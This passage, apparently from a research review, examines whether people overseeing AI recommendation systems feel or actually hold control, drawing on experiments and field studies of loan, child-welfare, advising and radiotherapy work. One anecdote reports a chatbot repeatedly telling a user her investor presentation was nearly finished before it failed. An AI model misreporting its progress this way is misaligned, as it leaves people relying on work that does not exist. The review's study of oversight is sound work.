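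The researchers measured subjective control by asking participants to rate four statements after each round and say how content they were with the decisions on four patients. They measured normative control by counting the decisions that an experienced ambulance nurse had judged to be within the guidelines. They measured moral control by comparing decisions with what each participant had said earlier about giving priority by age, gender, marital status or profession.

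| Arrangement | Decisions within the guidelines | Match with own values (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | Fewest | −0.02 |
| Agent advises | More | 0.12 |
| Participant and agent divide the patients | Most | −0.22 |
| Agent decides | Not reliably more than alone | −0.14 |

The arrangement clearly affected how often decisions followed the guidelines, but ratings of control did not differ significantly (the reported statistics imply a p-value of about 0.10), and moral control was close to zero throughout. According to the paper's abstract, participants were able to exercise more control when the agent advised them or shared the work, but the control ratings do not support this. Participants did report less moral strain when the agent decided, but they liked that arrangement least, and several told the experiment leader that they felt less involved.

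This is weak evidence that felt control stayed the same, because the analysis included only 19 people's ratings and the statements they rated had little to do with control. The statements were about keeping an overview, time pressure, whether the decisions had been appropriate and whether care was well distributed. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that someone could approve of the distribution while having no control over the agent.

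The other two measures also have problems. Following guidelines shows that decisions were good by a certain standard, but not who controlled them. Participants followed the guidelines least when they worked alone, even though they made every decision themselves. They always worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the later improvement. The nurse also judged each patient without considering how many beds were free, so a participant who saved a bed for a sicker patient might count as breaking the guidelines.

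The researchers suspect that their questions were too shallow to bring out people's moral values. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in the third arrangement the agent's formula used the participants' own answers and its decisions still did not match them. The scoring probably missed those values even when they influenced a decision.

Dividing control into components is still useful because it lets a study find that people feel in control when the results show they are not. However, none of the measures counted how often the agent gave bad advice and how often the participant rejected it, which is the most important figure for someone overseeing an advisory AI system.

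### Predicting when an AI will fail

An overseer can prevent harm only by stopping the system beforehand, so she has to judge from what she has seen so far whether it is about to fail. The loan officer similarly must decide today about a loan that may go wrong in two years. If she can't tell which recommendations will turn out badly, her power to reject them is of little use.

*Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) measured this ability with a video game in which a player lands a spaceship between two flags. At a laboratory in Zurich, 119 students first played 30 rounds themselves and landed successfully in about one in ten. They then watched recordings of 20 flights by an AI system and 20 by a human operator, seeing between half and three quarters of each flight before predicting whether it would succeed. Both pilots succeeded equally often, but humans tended to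 steady the ship above the landing pad and then descend, while the AI system tended to land outside the flags and slide the ship across the ground.

Participants predicted about 67 per cent of the human's landings correctly and about 58 per cent of the AI system's. Knowing which pilot they were watching made no difference, so the gap seems to have been caused by the AI system's unfamiliar way of flying rather than the label "AI". Kandul and colleagues note that both figures are above the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. But 60 per cent of the landings succeeded, so a participant who answered "success" every time would have done slightly better on the AI system than the average participant did.

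If these participants had been able to abort landings, they would have stopped about 22 of 40 crashes and 23 of 60 good landings by the AI system, based on the rates for those who knew who was flying. More than half of their interventions would have been mistakes. With the human pilot, they would have stopped about 26 crashes and 18 good landings.

Participants did not notice that the AI system was harder to predict than the human pilot. When asked how many landings they had predicted correctly, they gave about the same number for both. That number was close to the truth for the AI and somewhat too low for the human, so they weren't overconfident overall. Participants who were better at landing themselves also rated their predictions more highly. Their estimates of their own success rose by about 2 percentage points for every 10 points of landing skill, but their actual predictions did not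 improve. A bank that picked its most experienced lenders as overseers might similarly get overseers who are more confident but no better at the job.

The experiment did not measure felt control, and the students could not intervene. It also resembles watching a system act more than reading its advice. The loan officer can check a recommendation against the applicant's file, and she may find a wrong income figure without knowing how the system generally behaves. When the file does not reveal an error, she is in the same position as the students.

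### Settings that do nothing and settings that work

If people misjudge their control, they may be satisfied with controls that have no effect. The psychologist Ellen Langer named this tendency in *The Illusion of Control* (1975). In her best-known experiment, some office workers chose their own lottery ticket and others were given one. When asked later what they would sell it for, those who had chosen wanted more than four times as much on average, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

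Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in a paper also called *The Illusion of Control*, found something similar with settings for a social media feed. People were more satisfied with their feed when it came with controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed was not what they expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the controls worked at random, and people who blame their own choice of settings have no reason to suspect that the controls don't work.

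This result supports the warning about pseudo-choices, but it concerns satisfaction. A feed has no wrong answers to catch, and people find it hard to judge whether a setting has improved it. A "risk tolerance" slider that does nothing might make a loan officer more content without making her less careful with the files.

Real controls can also have the opposite effect on how people feel. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) gave 64 students, about half of them in computer science, 30 minutes to work out how a classification system made its decisions. The system offered counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest changes to a case that would have altered the decision. For example, the explanation for a refused loan might be that the bank would have approved it if the applicant had earned 3,000 euros more.

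The students looked at ten abstract cases with features labelled A to F, so that knowledge of the world could not help them. All could request as many explanations as they liked. For one group, the settings that generated the explanations stayed fixed. For another, the system varied the settings at random. The third group had sliders to exclude particular features or make them more or less likely to change.

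| | Fixed settings | Random settings | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration (cases selected plus requests for explanations) | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Tested understanding, out of 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding, 1 to 7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

Students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, found the work more demanding and frustrating, and understood the system no better. Satisfaction with the explanations did not differ between the groups. The task may have been too simple for sliders to help, since every group scored high on the test. With about 21 people per group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

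Self-rated understanding was lowest in the group with the most control. Westphal and colleagues had found the opposite when people could adjust recommendations, as those people thought they understood the system better. Perhaps the results differ because people could change different things. A person who edits a recommendation sees her own number take effect, while a student who moved a slider had to interpret ten new explanations. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the students with fixed settings overestimated their understanding because they had seen less of the system's complexity. On that view, working with real controls made the other students more realistic about how much they understood.

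### Confidence when the AI is wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a Wharton School preprint, has the clearest figures on what people do with wrong advice. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgement. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over a limited task, as with a calculator, and keep thinking about the rest.

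In three experiments, 1,372 people solved seven puzzles of a type where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a familiar example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to an AI chatbot could choose whether to consult it and could give any answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

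The first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 121 had no chatbot. The others had one and consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 93 per cent of the time if it was right and 80 per cent if it was wrong.

| First experiment | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 46% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 32% |

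People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave more wrong answers. Some of the 12-point difference in confidence was justified, since the chatbot was right about half of the time and people with it solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles. But that was only about 5 points more than people without it solved.

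The 80 per cent figure also exaggerates how many people gave up their own judgement. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of first, and participants without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many who gave the chatbot's answer would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in correct answers from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure of the harm. A wrong answer also doesn't prove a lack of scrutiny, because a person who checked the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would have given the same answer.

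In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked people to rate their confidence after every puzzle. Ratings averaged 82 when the chatbot was available and 78 when it was not. The ratings did not differ significantly between puzzles where the chatbot was right and puzzles where it was wrong. People were right somewhat more often when they were more confident, but an overseer who checked only when she felt uneasy would still miss most of the chatbot's errors.

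*Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a 2026 paper on AI and self-assessment, describes a possible reason why feeling in control may not match being in control. It summarises an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI system expressed, and stayed high after the system was gone. Feedback on their performance only partly reduced this effect.

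### Errors of action and inaction

Shaw and Nave describe cognitive surrender as broader than automation bias, which usually refers to people either following a system that is wrong or failing to act because the system gave no sign that they should. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column in The Straits Times, gives examples of both errors. Drivers have followed navigation systems into rivers, and students in a simulated emergency followed a robot away from the fire exit. In a test at Volvo, almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

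The people in the Volvo test are the closest to a human on the loop, since the car would crash unless they acted. The column concludes that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than no human control at all. That is plausible, because an organisation that relies on an overseer may leave out other safeguards. But these examples cannot establish it, because none compares people who felt in control with people who did not.

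### False comfort or a reason to keep checking

Feeling in control may falsely reassure overseers, so that they stop looking for errors. In that case, employers would have reason to remind them how little they control. But the feeling may instead motivate overseers to keep checking, because they believe their checks affect the result. Employers would then have reason to give them more to decide.

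Good evidence supports the false-comfort view's claim that confidence can rise without a matching improvement in decisions. Participants with a chatbot were nearly as sure of wrong answers as of right ones. Sele and Chugunova found that people who could adjust recommendations were more confident but slightly less accurate. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers cited in *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), those with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking.

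But this evidence is about confidence in an answer or a system, which is different from believing that one controls the outcome. Somebody who copies a chatbot's answer may be sure that it is right yet feel that she contributed nothing. Low felt control would then accompany poor checking, as the motive view predicts. The survey also does not show whether confidence reduces effort or whether those who make less effort come to rely on the system and think well of it.

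Two studies offer some evidence that feeling in control motivates people. In the drone task, people who felt more autonomous were more accurate, although they rated their autonomy after seeing the results. In the slider study, students randomly assigned real control explored much more, but they did not learn measurably more from it. In the triage simulation, participants reported less involvement once the agent decided by itself. This cannot explain why the agent's decisions followed the guidelines less often, because participants no longer had any influence on them.

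Shaw and Nave's third experiment shows that people can be led to check a chatbot's answers more. Half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among participants who consulted the chatbot, this group rejected 42 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent for the other half. They also rejected fewer of its right answers (8 per cent compared with 12), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

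All participants were equally free to ignore the chatbot, so the improvement did not come from giving them more freedom. Their confidence did not rise and was, if anything, slightly lower. Actual control can therefore improve without people becoming more confident. The experiment combined money with feedback, so how much each contributed is unknown. With both, participants still followed more than half of the wrong answers they received.

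The two views can both be true. A motive to check helps only if the person can find the errors. Anyone could in principle solve the puzzles by thinking longer, but participants in the forecasting task had no information that the model lacked. Comfort is most dangerous where errors are rare and nobody learns of them, because an overseer who is wrong about her own ability then has no way to find out.

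To test which view is right, researchers could give half of a group of loan officers a slider with no effect, plant errors in the recommendations, and record both kinds of change for everyone. Officers with the slider should catch fewer errors if felt control is a false comfort, and more if it is a motive. The studies of ineffective controls recorded satisfaction or the price of a lottery ticket, so we can't use them to decide between the views.

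A bank can find out which of its officers resemble the one who caught eight errors without waiting for the answer. It could add old applications with known outcomes to the daily files, attach wrong recommendations to some of them, and later tell each officer which errors she missed. This is the kind of feedback participants received in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, and it might lead the second officer to lower her rating from 6.

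## Field studies and surveys of people who work with recommendations

In an experiment, researchers can plant errors and randomly assign people to different arrangements, but the task usually ends within an hour or two. Professionals may use the same system for years, under a manager, and some remember doing the job without it. Researchers usually study these professionals by interviewing them, watching them work or reading their records, and seldom ask them to rate their control. The evidence about felt control therefore comes from how people describe their jobs and what they do when they want more influence.

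### Loan consultants who could not overrule the system

Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied loan consultants at a large German banking group. Their job is much like that of the invented loan officer in the earlier examples. The group's software originally recommended decisions, which the consultants could change or ignore. A version launched in 2017, which the researchers call CleverLoan, decides by itself on private loans of up to 100,000 dollars and sets the terms. The consultant enters the customer's details and clicks a button. Within minutes she sees an approval or a refusal, with a script for explaining it to the customer. The form has no field for anything else she knows about the customer, and she cannot change the result.

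The consultant no longer has the authority that makes somebody an overseer. She still meets the literal definition of a human in the loop, because no decision takes effect until she has contributed the data. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in healthcare, finance and management, separates authority, which belongs to whoever issues a decision, from accountability, which falls on whoever must justify it or bear the consequences. The consultants had lost their authority but still had to explain refusals to customers, without knowing how the system had made the decisions.

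In 2019 the researchers interviewed 39 consultants, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people at the company that supplied the software. Consultants who had granted loans before CleverLoan mostly felt demoted. One said, "I feel more like a data entry assistant." They had thought of themselves as problem solvers, and one had compared the job to being a mayor or a pastor.

Some consultants got round the system by working out which entries mattered and altering them. One explained that CleverLoan refused people who had lived in Germany for less than a year but did not necessarily verify this, so changing one year to two might turn the refusal into an approval. Another suggested that consultants did such things partly "to get back a certain capability".

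The bank had removed the consultants' formal control, the recognised right to change or reject a decision. They kept some informal control, or influence without that right, because the system depended on them for its data. Consultants who altered entries felt they could at least partly affect the decision, though someone reading only the bank's rules would have concluded that they had no control.

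It is less clear whether the consultants had actual control, because they may not have known which refusals were wrong. One consultant said the temptation to alter entries arose when a customer seemed nice. The bank had blamed this sort of personal judgement for its high default rates, and it credits CleverLoan with lowering them. Strich and colleagues do not report whether customers repaid the loans that consultants obtained with altered entries, so we can't tell whether the consultants were correcting the system's errors or adding their own.

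A false entry is also a worse safeguard than a formal override, even when the consultant is right. Suppose she thinks the length-of-residence rule is too strict and enters two years instead of one, and the customer repays the loan. CleverLoan adjusts its criteria to customers' repayment behaviour, but it would record a good loan to someone with two years' residence, which provides no evidence about recent arrivals. An override with a stated reason would have given the bank some evidence against the rule.

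The consultants' informal control also depended on the supplier tolerating it. The supplier could see when somebody changed an entry after a refusal. Its former chief executive said that it usually ignored a single consultant doing this but responded to a cluster of cases in one branch. Other consultants turned to parts of the job that the system left to them, such as using its alerts to approach customers who had applied for loans elsewhere, or selling savings plans and investments in the time they saved.

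Consultants who had come from the service desk, or had recently joined the bank, described the same job as a promotion because they could now do work that had once required years of training. One said that "you can't actually make mistakes", and another was glad that a refusal was final because it spared her an argument with the customer. Like the newcomer in the loan example, they had no earlier freedom to miss. They had gained status and a feeling of competence, but their satisfaction does not show that they felt in control of lending, and some welcomed not having to make the decision.

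Strich and colleagues interviewed people at one point in time, so the contrast between the old job and the new one relies on memory. They had no comparison group of consultants at branches without the system, and their 39 interviewees would not include anyone who had resigned over it. Along with the system, the bank moved less qualified staff into the consultants' occupation, which lowered its prestige, and prescribed how consultants should talk to customers. Either change could explain why the experienced consultants felt diminished. Strich and colleagues do not report how many consultants altered entries, so the study shows that this happens but not how common it is.

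Other lenders leave people more authority. HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, describes risk analysts who examine applications when the system's recommendation is ambiguous, and who make the final decision.

### Call screeners who could depart from the score

The right to overrule a system gives people little control if they are afraid to use it. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) studied people who have this right at the child protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. When somebody reports that a child may be at risk, a call screener gathers information and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If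 the score is 18 or higher, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor who decides against it must override the default and explain why in writing.

The researchers spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They listened in on 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool. They also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or roughly one every six minutes.

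Workers departed from the score when they had information that the model lacked. In one case, the score seemed high because the records included the child's father, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative whom the model could not take into account. Screeners also discounted high scores that seemed to come from parents repeatedly reporting each other during a custody dispute. The model counts each new report as a sign of risk, but screeners can judge the caller's motive because they have spoken to the caller.

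Participants in the forecasting experiments had no such knowledge to draw on. Kawakami and colleagues cite an earlier statistical analysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which Allegheny's workers reliably detected and overrode erroneous scores. De-Arteaga's team could only guess how the workers did it, but the observations suggest that they drew on this kind of knowledge. According to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by GroupLens, a research group involved in this work, workers' decisions also reduced the racial disparities in the tool's recommendations, although this does not prove that the individual decisions were right.

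It is also hard to say when a score is wrong. The tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, while most workers wanted to know whether the child was safe now. One screener pointed out that only the agency can remove children, so investigating a family makes removal more likely. A worker who rejects a high score because the child is in no immediate danger may be right about the danger even if the agency removes the child a year later. Kawakami and colleagues warn that comparing how well workers and the tool predict removal may mean judging workers on a task they are not doing.

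### Pressure to agree

The workers were allowed to override the tool but did not feel free to do so. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often workers overrode the highest scores. Nobody had told the workers what rate was acceptable, but they believed they had exceeded an unspoken limit in some months. One supervisor said that "someone's watching" to make sure that most high scores led to an investigation. Several workers admitted that they sometimes followed the tool against their own judgement. Having to explain overrides in writing also deterred them, because they found it tedious and doubted that anybody used the explanations.

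One screener told the researchers that the score had never caused her to change a recommendation, but they then saw her change one. She had intended to recommend against an investigation, but switched when she saw a high score, saying, "I have to recommend it." She didn't have to, because the score was below the level at which the override procedure applied. She had less control than she had claimed in the interview and, at that moment, felt she had less than the rules gave her.

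Interviews alone can mislead, since without the observation the study would have recorded only her first statement. She also relied on the score without trusting it, because she thought she was obliged to follow it. A researcher who had seen only the final decisions might have called her switch automation bias.

Unclear rules may be harder on people than strict ones. In workshops on supervising an AI system that grades tests, Faas and colleagues found that people could choose how to carry out their checks, but felt less in control because they were unsure what they were allowed to decide and what they would be held accountable for. The hotline workers were similarly unsure how many overrides were too many. They also faced an opposing pressure to limit investigations, because each one adds to a caseworker's load. One supervisor decided against investigating a case with a middling score of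 13, partly to spare the caseworkers.

Workers also believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to. When they sent in comments about scores that seemed wrong, they mostly received no reply or an explanation of why the score was right, so some gave up. If they remembered correctly, the decline in disagreement would look like growing trust to anyone who saw only the figures.

### What the workers knew of the model

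The county publishes documents about the tool but deliberately tells workers little about how it functions, because the tool's designers feared that people who understood it would manipulate the entries. Even after years of daily use, most workers did not know which data it used. They tried to work out how it behaved by guessing the score before running it, discussing surprising results with colleagues, and running it with and without a particular family member to see what changed. Kawakami and colleagues compared some of the resulting beliefs with the model's documentation.

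| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports raise the score | They do |
| More people on a report raise the score | More parents, victims or alleged perpetrators do, but more children lower it |
| Contact with public services raises the score | Some records raise it and others lower it, and the model stopped using welfare records in 2018 |
| Younger children get higher scores | Largely true |
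| The current allegation hardly matters (some workers) | The model has used broad categories of allegation since 2018 |

These beliefs affected decisions. A worker who thinks a family's size has inflated the score will discount the score, and if the family is large because it has many children, she will do so for the wrong reason. Actual control depends partly on knowledge the county had chosen to withhold. Secrecy also did not entirely prevent manipulation. One worker avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering them, so that she would not raise the score unfairly. The consultants in Germany also had no official information about the algorithm, and some of them tricked it anyway.

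Surprisingly, this happened in Allegheny even though the hotline had a formal way to disagree. But workers have to explain an override, and managers discuss how many there are, while entering less information attracts no attention. People may therefore use workarounds when formal control is burdensome, as well as when they have none. The evidence for this is a single worker's remark, and holding back a doubtful allegation is much milder than inventing a year of residence.

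Some workers valued the tool. Supervisors and several screeners used the score when they were undecided, and one thought it might offset her own biases about things such as a dirty house. The study had thirteen volunteers from one office, so it cannot show how common any of these views were. It also had no comparison group without the tool. Five of the thirteen had never done their current job without it, so those five could describe how much influence they had but not how much they had lost.

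### College advisers and their discretion

Interviews show how people explain their decisions, but not whether their judgement adds anything. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for statistical evidence of such judgement in records from Georgia State University, where an early-warning system estimated which students were at risk and advisers met the students and decided what to do. The system didn't prescribe a remedy, so it left advisers more to decide than a loan recommendation leaves a loan officer.

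The records come from a randomised trial with 1,037 students. The university assigned 520 of them to a programme that combined the warnings with regular reviews of their degree plans and timely help. Five advisers, no more than three at a time, held 5,269 meetings with these students. After each meeting, the advisers marked what they had done on a list of 20 interventions, such as telling the student to correct her schedule or seek career counselling. They also added 1,888 comments in their own words.

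The researchers' test compares students who look alike in the data available to an algorithm. For example, two students may have the same school grades, test scores and family finances, but the adviser sends one to career counselling because she has said she hates her subject, which no database records. If students who receive an intervention later do reliably better or worse than similar students who do not, the adviser's choice may have reflected something the data lacked. Five kinds of intervention showed such a difference (p < 0.05), and Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two in three of advisers' interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted". The comments support this, with many references to money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances.

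The word "plausibly" is needed because passing the test is necessary for expert targeting but does not prove it. Career counselling, for example, might help everyone who receives it, however the adviser chose them. The researchers show mathematically that records of this sort cannot establish expert targeting on their own. With 20 interventions, each tested once, about one might also be expected to pass by luck.

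In the trial, students in the programme had higher grades and had earned more credits after four years, and their graduation rate was 7 per cent higher after six. These gains cannot be attributed to the advisers' discretion, because the university introduced the warnings, the reviews and the specially trained advisers together. Georgia State was the only one of eleven participating institutions with significant positive effects. If discretion made the difference there, either it apparently did not do so elsewhere or the other advisers had less time or skill to exercise it.

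The researchers did not have access to the system's past predictions, so they could not identify cases in which an adviser disagreed with a warning. The records also did not include any ratings of control. The study is evidence that people with room for judgement use knowledge that the system lacks, which is part of actual control. An adviser who made such decisions every day might feel highly autonomous, or might feel that the warnings determined whom she saw and left her little time for anyone else.

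### A year with an AI treatment planner

Most of this research studies people at one point in time, working with a system they already have. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, instead followed the first twelve months of routine use of an AI system for planning radiation treatment at a North American hospital group. The system, which they call RadPlan, proposes how to distribute the radiation to destroy the tumour and spare healthy organs. Clinicians can review and adjust the plan, so the system is advisory.

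The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (specialists who draw up the treatment plans) and 8 administrators. Over the year, the researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which clinicians thought aloud as they worked.

In the early results, planning took 15 per cent less time, the plans were slightly better and clinicians reported more confidence. But the researchers noticed people checking less. A dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's plan, because it looked good enough. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complex plan, but now did so less often.

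By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without RadPlan, they succeeded but took longer than they used to. One physicist said he sometimes doubted himself even when he disagreed with RadPlan. Early on, participants had called it a "teammate" or an "assistant", but later some feared becoming "button-pushers" or "rubber stampers".

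The clinicians still had the right to change a plan, but they seem to have become less able to judge when they should, and less confident in that judgement. The consultants at the German bank, by contrast, kept their expertise but lost their authority overnight. An oncologist whose skills have declined could truthfully report complete freedom on the drone study's autonomy statements and still miss a bad plan.

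The decline was uneven. Clinicians checked the plan more closely in unusual cases, and one senior oncologist ignored RadPlan altogether when the anatomy was difficult. Less experienced staff sometimes felt falsely secure even with complex cases. Some people took precautions, such as making one plan a week without the system. A physicist set up a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output, and whoever came closest won a coffee. The hotline workers in Allegheny had invented a similar game to learn how their tool worked, and this one also kept the physicists in practice.

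The evidence for change over time is weaker than "year-long" suggests. The paper reports 24 interviews and marks 24 participants as interviewed, so the researchers apparently interviewed each person once. The eight people interviewed in months two and three were therefore different from the six interviewed in months ten and eleven, and later interviewees may have been more worried to begin with. The workshop discussions may also have spread the idea of fading expertise. After one discussion of it, participants reinterpreted past near-misses as signs of fading expertise.

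The study had no comparison group of clinicians working without RadPlan, and its evidence for a loss of skill comes mainly from people's own accounts and an informal exercise without a recorded baseline. During the year, the researchers also added a display of who had made which planning decision, when and why, because clinicians had asked for help in judging RadPlan's proposals. The later findings apply to RadPlan with this display. The study reports no harm to patients, and plan quality stayed within acceptable limits. The findings are a good reason to measure skill before a system is introduced and again a year later, but they do not show how much skill people lose.

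### Daily chatbot users who feel more capable

People who choose to use an AI system can describe it very differently. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used AI chatbots every day. Between April and June 2025, the participants kept diaries, and the researchers interviewed them and observed them at home and at work. The study was ethnographic, so participants did not answer a standard question about control.

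People most often reported a stronger sense of agency. They felt better able to finish tasks, organise their thoughts, handle their emotions and deal with others. A smaller number felt better able to deal with institutions. One father said "I no longer feel that I'm out of control" after he had used a chatbot to learn about support for his autistic son and could question the clinicians.

Beacock and colleagues define agency as the ability to take meaningful action in the world, which they distinguish from a direct feeling of control over one's actions and their consequences. A chatbot can make someone feel more capable of running her life even if she has little sense of having caused any particular sentence it writes. The study therefore does not contradict the email experiment described earlier, in which people felt less agency when an AI system wrote their replies.

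Errors hardly affected chatbot use among people who also felt such gains. A business owner had asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it told her several times that the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting it failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her in much more important ways. A medical student who had received a false figure in some investment advice said he had never trusted the chatbot. Like the screener who followed a score she did not believe, he used the system despite doubting its accuracy, though he was free to stop.

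Participants with unstable lives, such as a woman working several jobs with little support from family or friends, tended to use chatbots for more purposes and to report the largest gains. The perceived gains also came with worries. One man who used AI for data analysis feared he was "getting dumb" and had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum.

The researchers recruited daily users, so the sample excluded anyone who had given up after a bad error. This matters particularly for the finding that errors do not put people off. All nine researchers worked for Google, which sells a chatbot, or for the consultancy Gemic. Participants estimated their own gains, and Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that feeling more capable may not make people more capable in the long run.

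Above all, these people chose when to ask a chatbot and did not have the job of approving what it produced, so they were not overseers. They compared life with a chatbot to life without one, while the experienced loan consultants compared their new job to one in which they had made the decisions themselves. Free choice about using the system could explain much of the difference in tone, but neither study tested this.

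### What workers expect and what the public wants

In interviews for *AI in the Workplace* (2026), seven IT workers were content with their present autonomy, and seven expected to keep it or gain more as AI spread. One argued that people would still make the critical decisions because someone must be legally accountable. That may be optimistic, since consultants at the German bank had to answer to customers for decisions they had not made. Service workers were similarly confident, and one looked forward to delegating unwanted tasks. Half of the healthcare workers expected to lose some autonomy to systems that would decide on their behalf. These predictions come from small groups, and people may be poor at imagining how a job will feel.

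Public opinion is different again, because it mostly concerns how people want others to make decisions. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 adults in Switzerland in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, with quotas for age, gender and language region. The questionnaire first explained AI as software that learns from data and can then make decisions or predictions. It covered seven decision-making scenarios and distinguished four levels of human control:

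- a person decides alone
- a person decides with AI assistance
- the AI system decides and a person can intervene
- the AI system decides alone

The share of respondents who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 per cent between the two surveys, and support for decisions by people alone rose from 18 to 26 per cent. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven scenarios. ChatGPT was released between the surveys, but much else changed too, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. The second survey is more than three years old.

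The middle two levels correspond to a human in the loop and a human on the loop, so the survey measures demand for these arrangements but not what it is like to work under them. Someone who wants a human to decide on her mortgage might be happy to follow software in her own job, and a loan consultant might resent a system that his customers prefer to his judgement.

Surveys of workers address the question more directly, but they have to distinguish people's actual power from how much power they feel they have. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review of research on AI and work, finds no validated measure of how firms divide decision rights between people and AI systems. Existing instruments measure either employees' perceived autonomy or how much the firm has delegated to technology. The review also cites a study of AI in manufacturing in which workers' perceived ability to influence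 decisions was the strongest predictor of their wellbeing. The causation could run either way, since being happy at work may also make people feel more influential.

The newcomers at the German bank might have rated their autonomy highly although they had no right to change any decision, and the experienced consultants might have rated theirs low although some were quietly changing decisions. A survey would need at least two questions: whether people may reject the system's decisions, and how far they believe they determine the outcome. Answers collected only after the system arrived would still mix its effects with those of new colleagues, new targets and the departure of people who disliked the system. A bank with more than 9,000 branches, as this group had, could introduce the system in some branches first and ask the same people in all branches both questions before and after.

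## How far the findings apply to monitoring AI systems

Most research on how much control people feel they have when working with AI systems covers people who decide each case with a system's help. In the loan officer's third arrangement, the software decides while she watches, and she can stop a case. If the bank moved her to this arrangement from one where she signed every loan, her work would change in five ways.

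| | She signs every loan | She monitors the system |
|---|---|---|
| If she does nothing | No loan goes out | The system's decision takes effect |
| Number of cases | As many as she can read | As many as the system can process |
| Her own judgement | She needs one for every file | She forms one only for the files she opens |
| Effect of stepping in | Her decision replaces the recommendation | She may never see what difference she made |
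| Pace of the work | One decision after another | Long stretches with little to do |

### Which findings should carry over

A lapse in attention lets a bad loan through when an officer only monitors, whereas it delays the loan when she has to sign. Findings about people who lose parts of a task should carry over to the monitor. In the flight simulator, participants felt least like the cause of a manoeuvre when the system did everything, but they could not intervene, and a stop button might have raised their ratings a little. The forecasting experiments are a weaker guide because they did not test a power that people rarely use. Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts could do so for every student, while a monitor may go weeks without stopping anything.

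Monitoring also differs from most of these experiments in the number of cases. Suppose the system decides 2,000 applications a day and gets 10 per cent of them wrong, and the officer has time to examine 40 (the figures are invented). If she picks the 40 at random, about four will be wrong, and even if she catches all four, about 196 other errors will go through. Findings about how well people spot errors in a case they read therefore apply only to the files she opens. Her control over lending as a whole depends mainly on how she chooses those files, a problem that participants with ten videos or twenty forecasts did not face. The spaceship experiment comes closer because its participants had to predict an AI system's failures, which they did poorly.

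The weight of advice can't be calculated for somebody who makes no estimate of her own. But the finding that people's judgements move towards advice they have already seen probably does apply to a monitor, because she sees the system's decision before she thinks about the case. To avoid this, a bank could ask her to judge every application first, but then automation would save her no time.

Participants in experiments often learn immediately whether their decisions were right, as the drone participants did, and their sense of autonomy can grow with practice. There is little reason to expect the same growth in a monitor who gets no such feedback. For example, a monitor who stops a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

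Short experiments also cannot show how months of monitoring affect people, so field studies are a better guide. The mining company's train drivers, for example, did work close to monitoring, and many of them were bored and dissatisfied.

### Does approval count as oversight?

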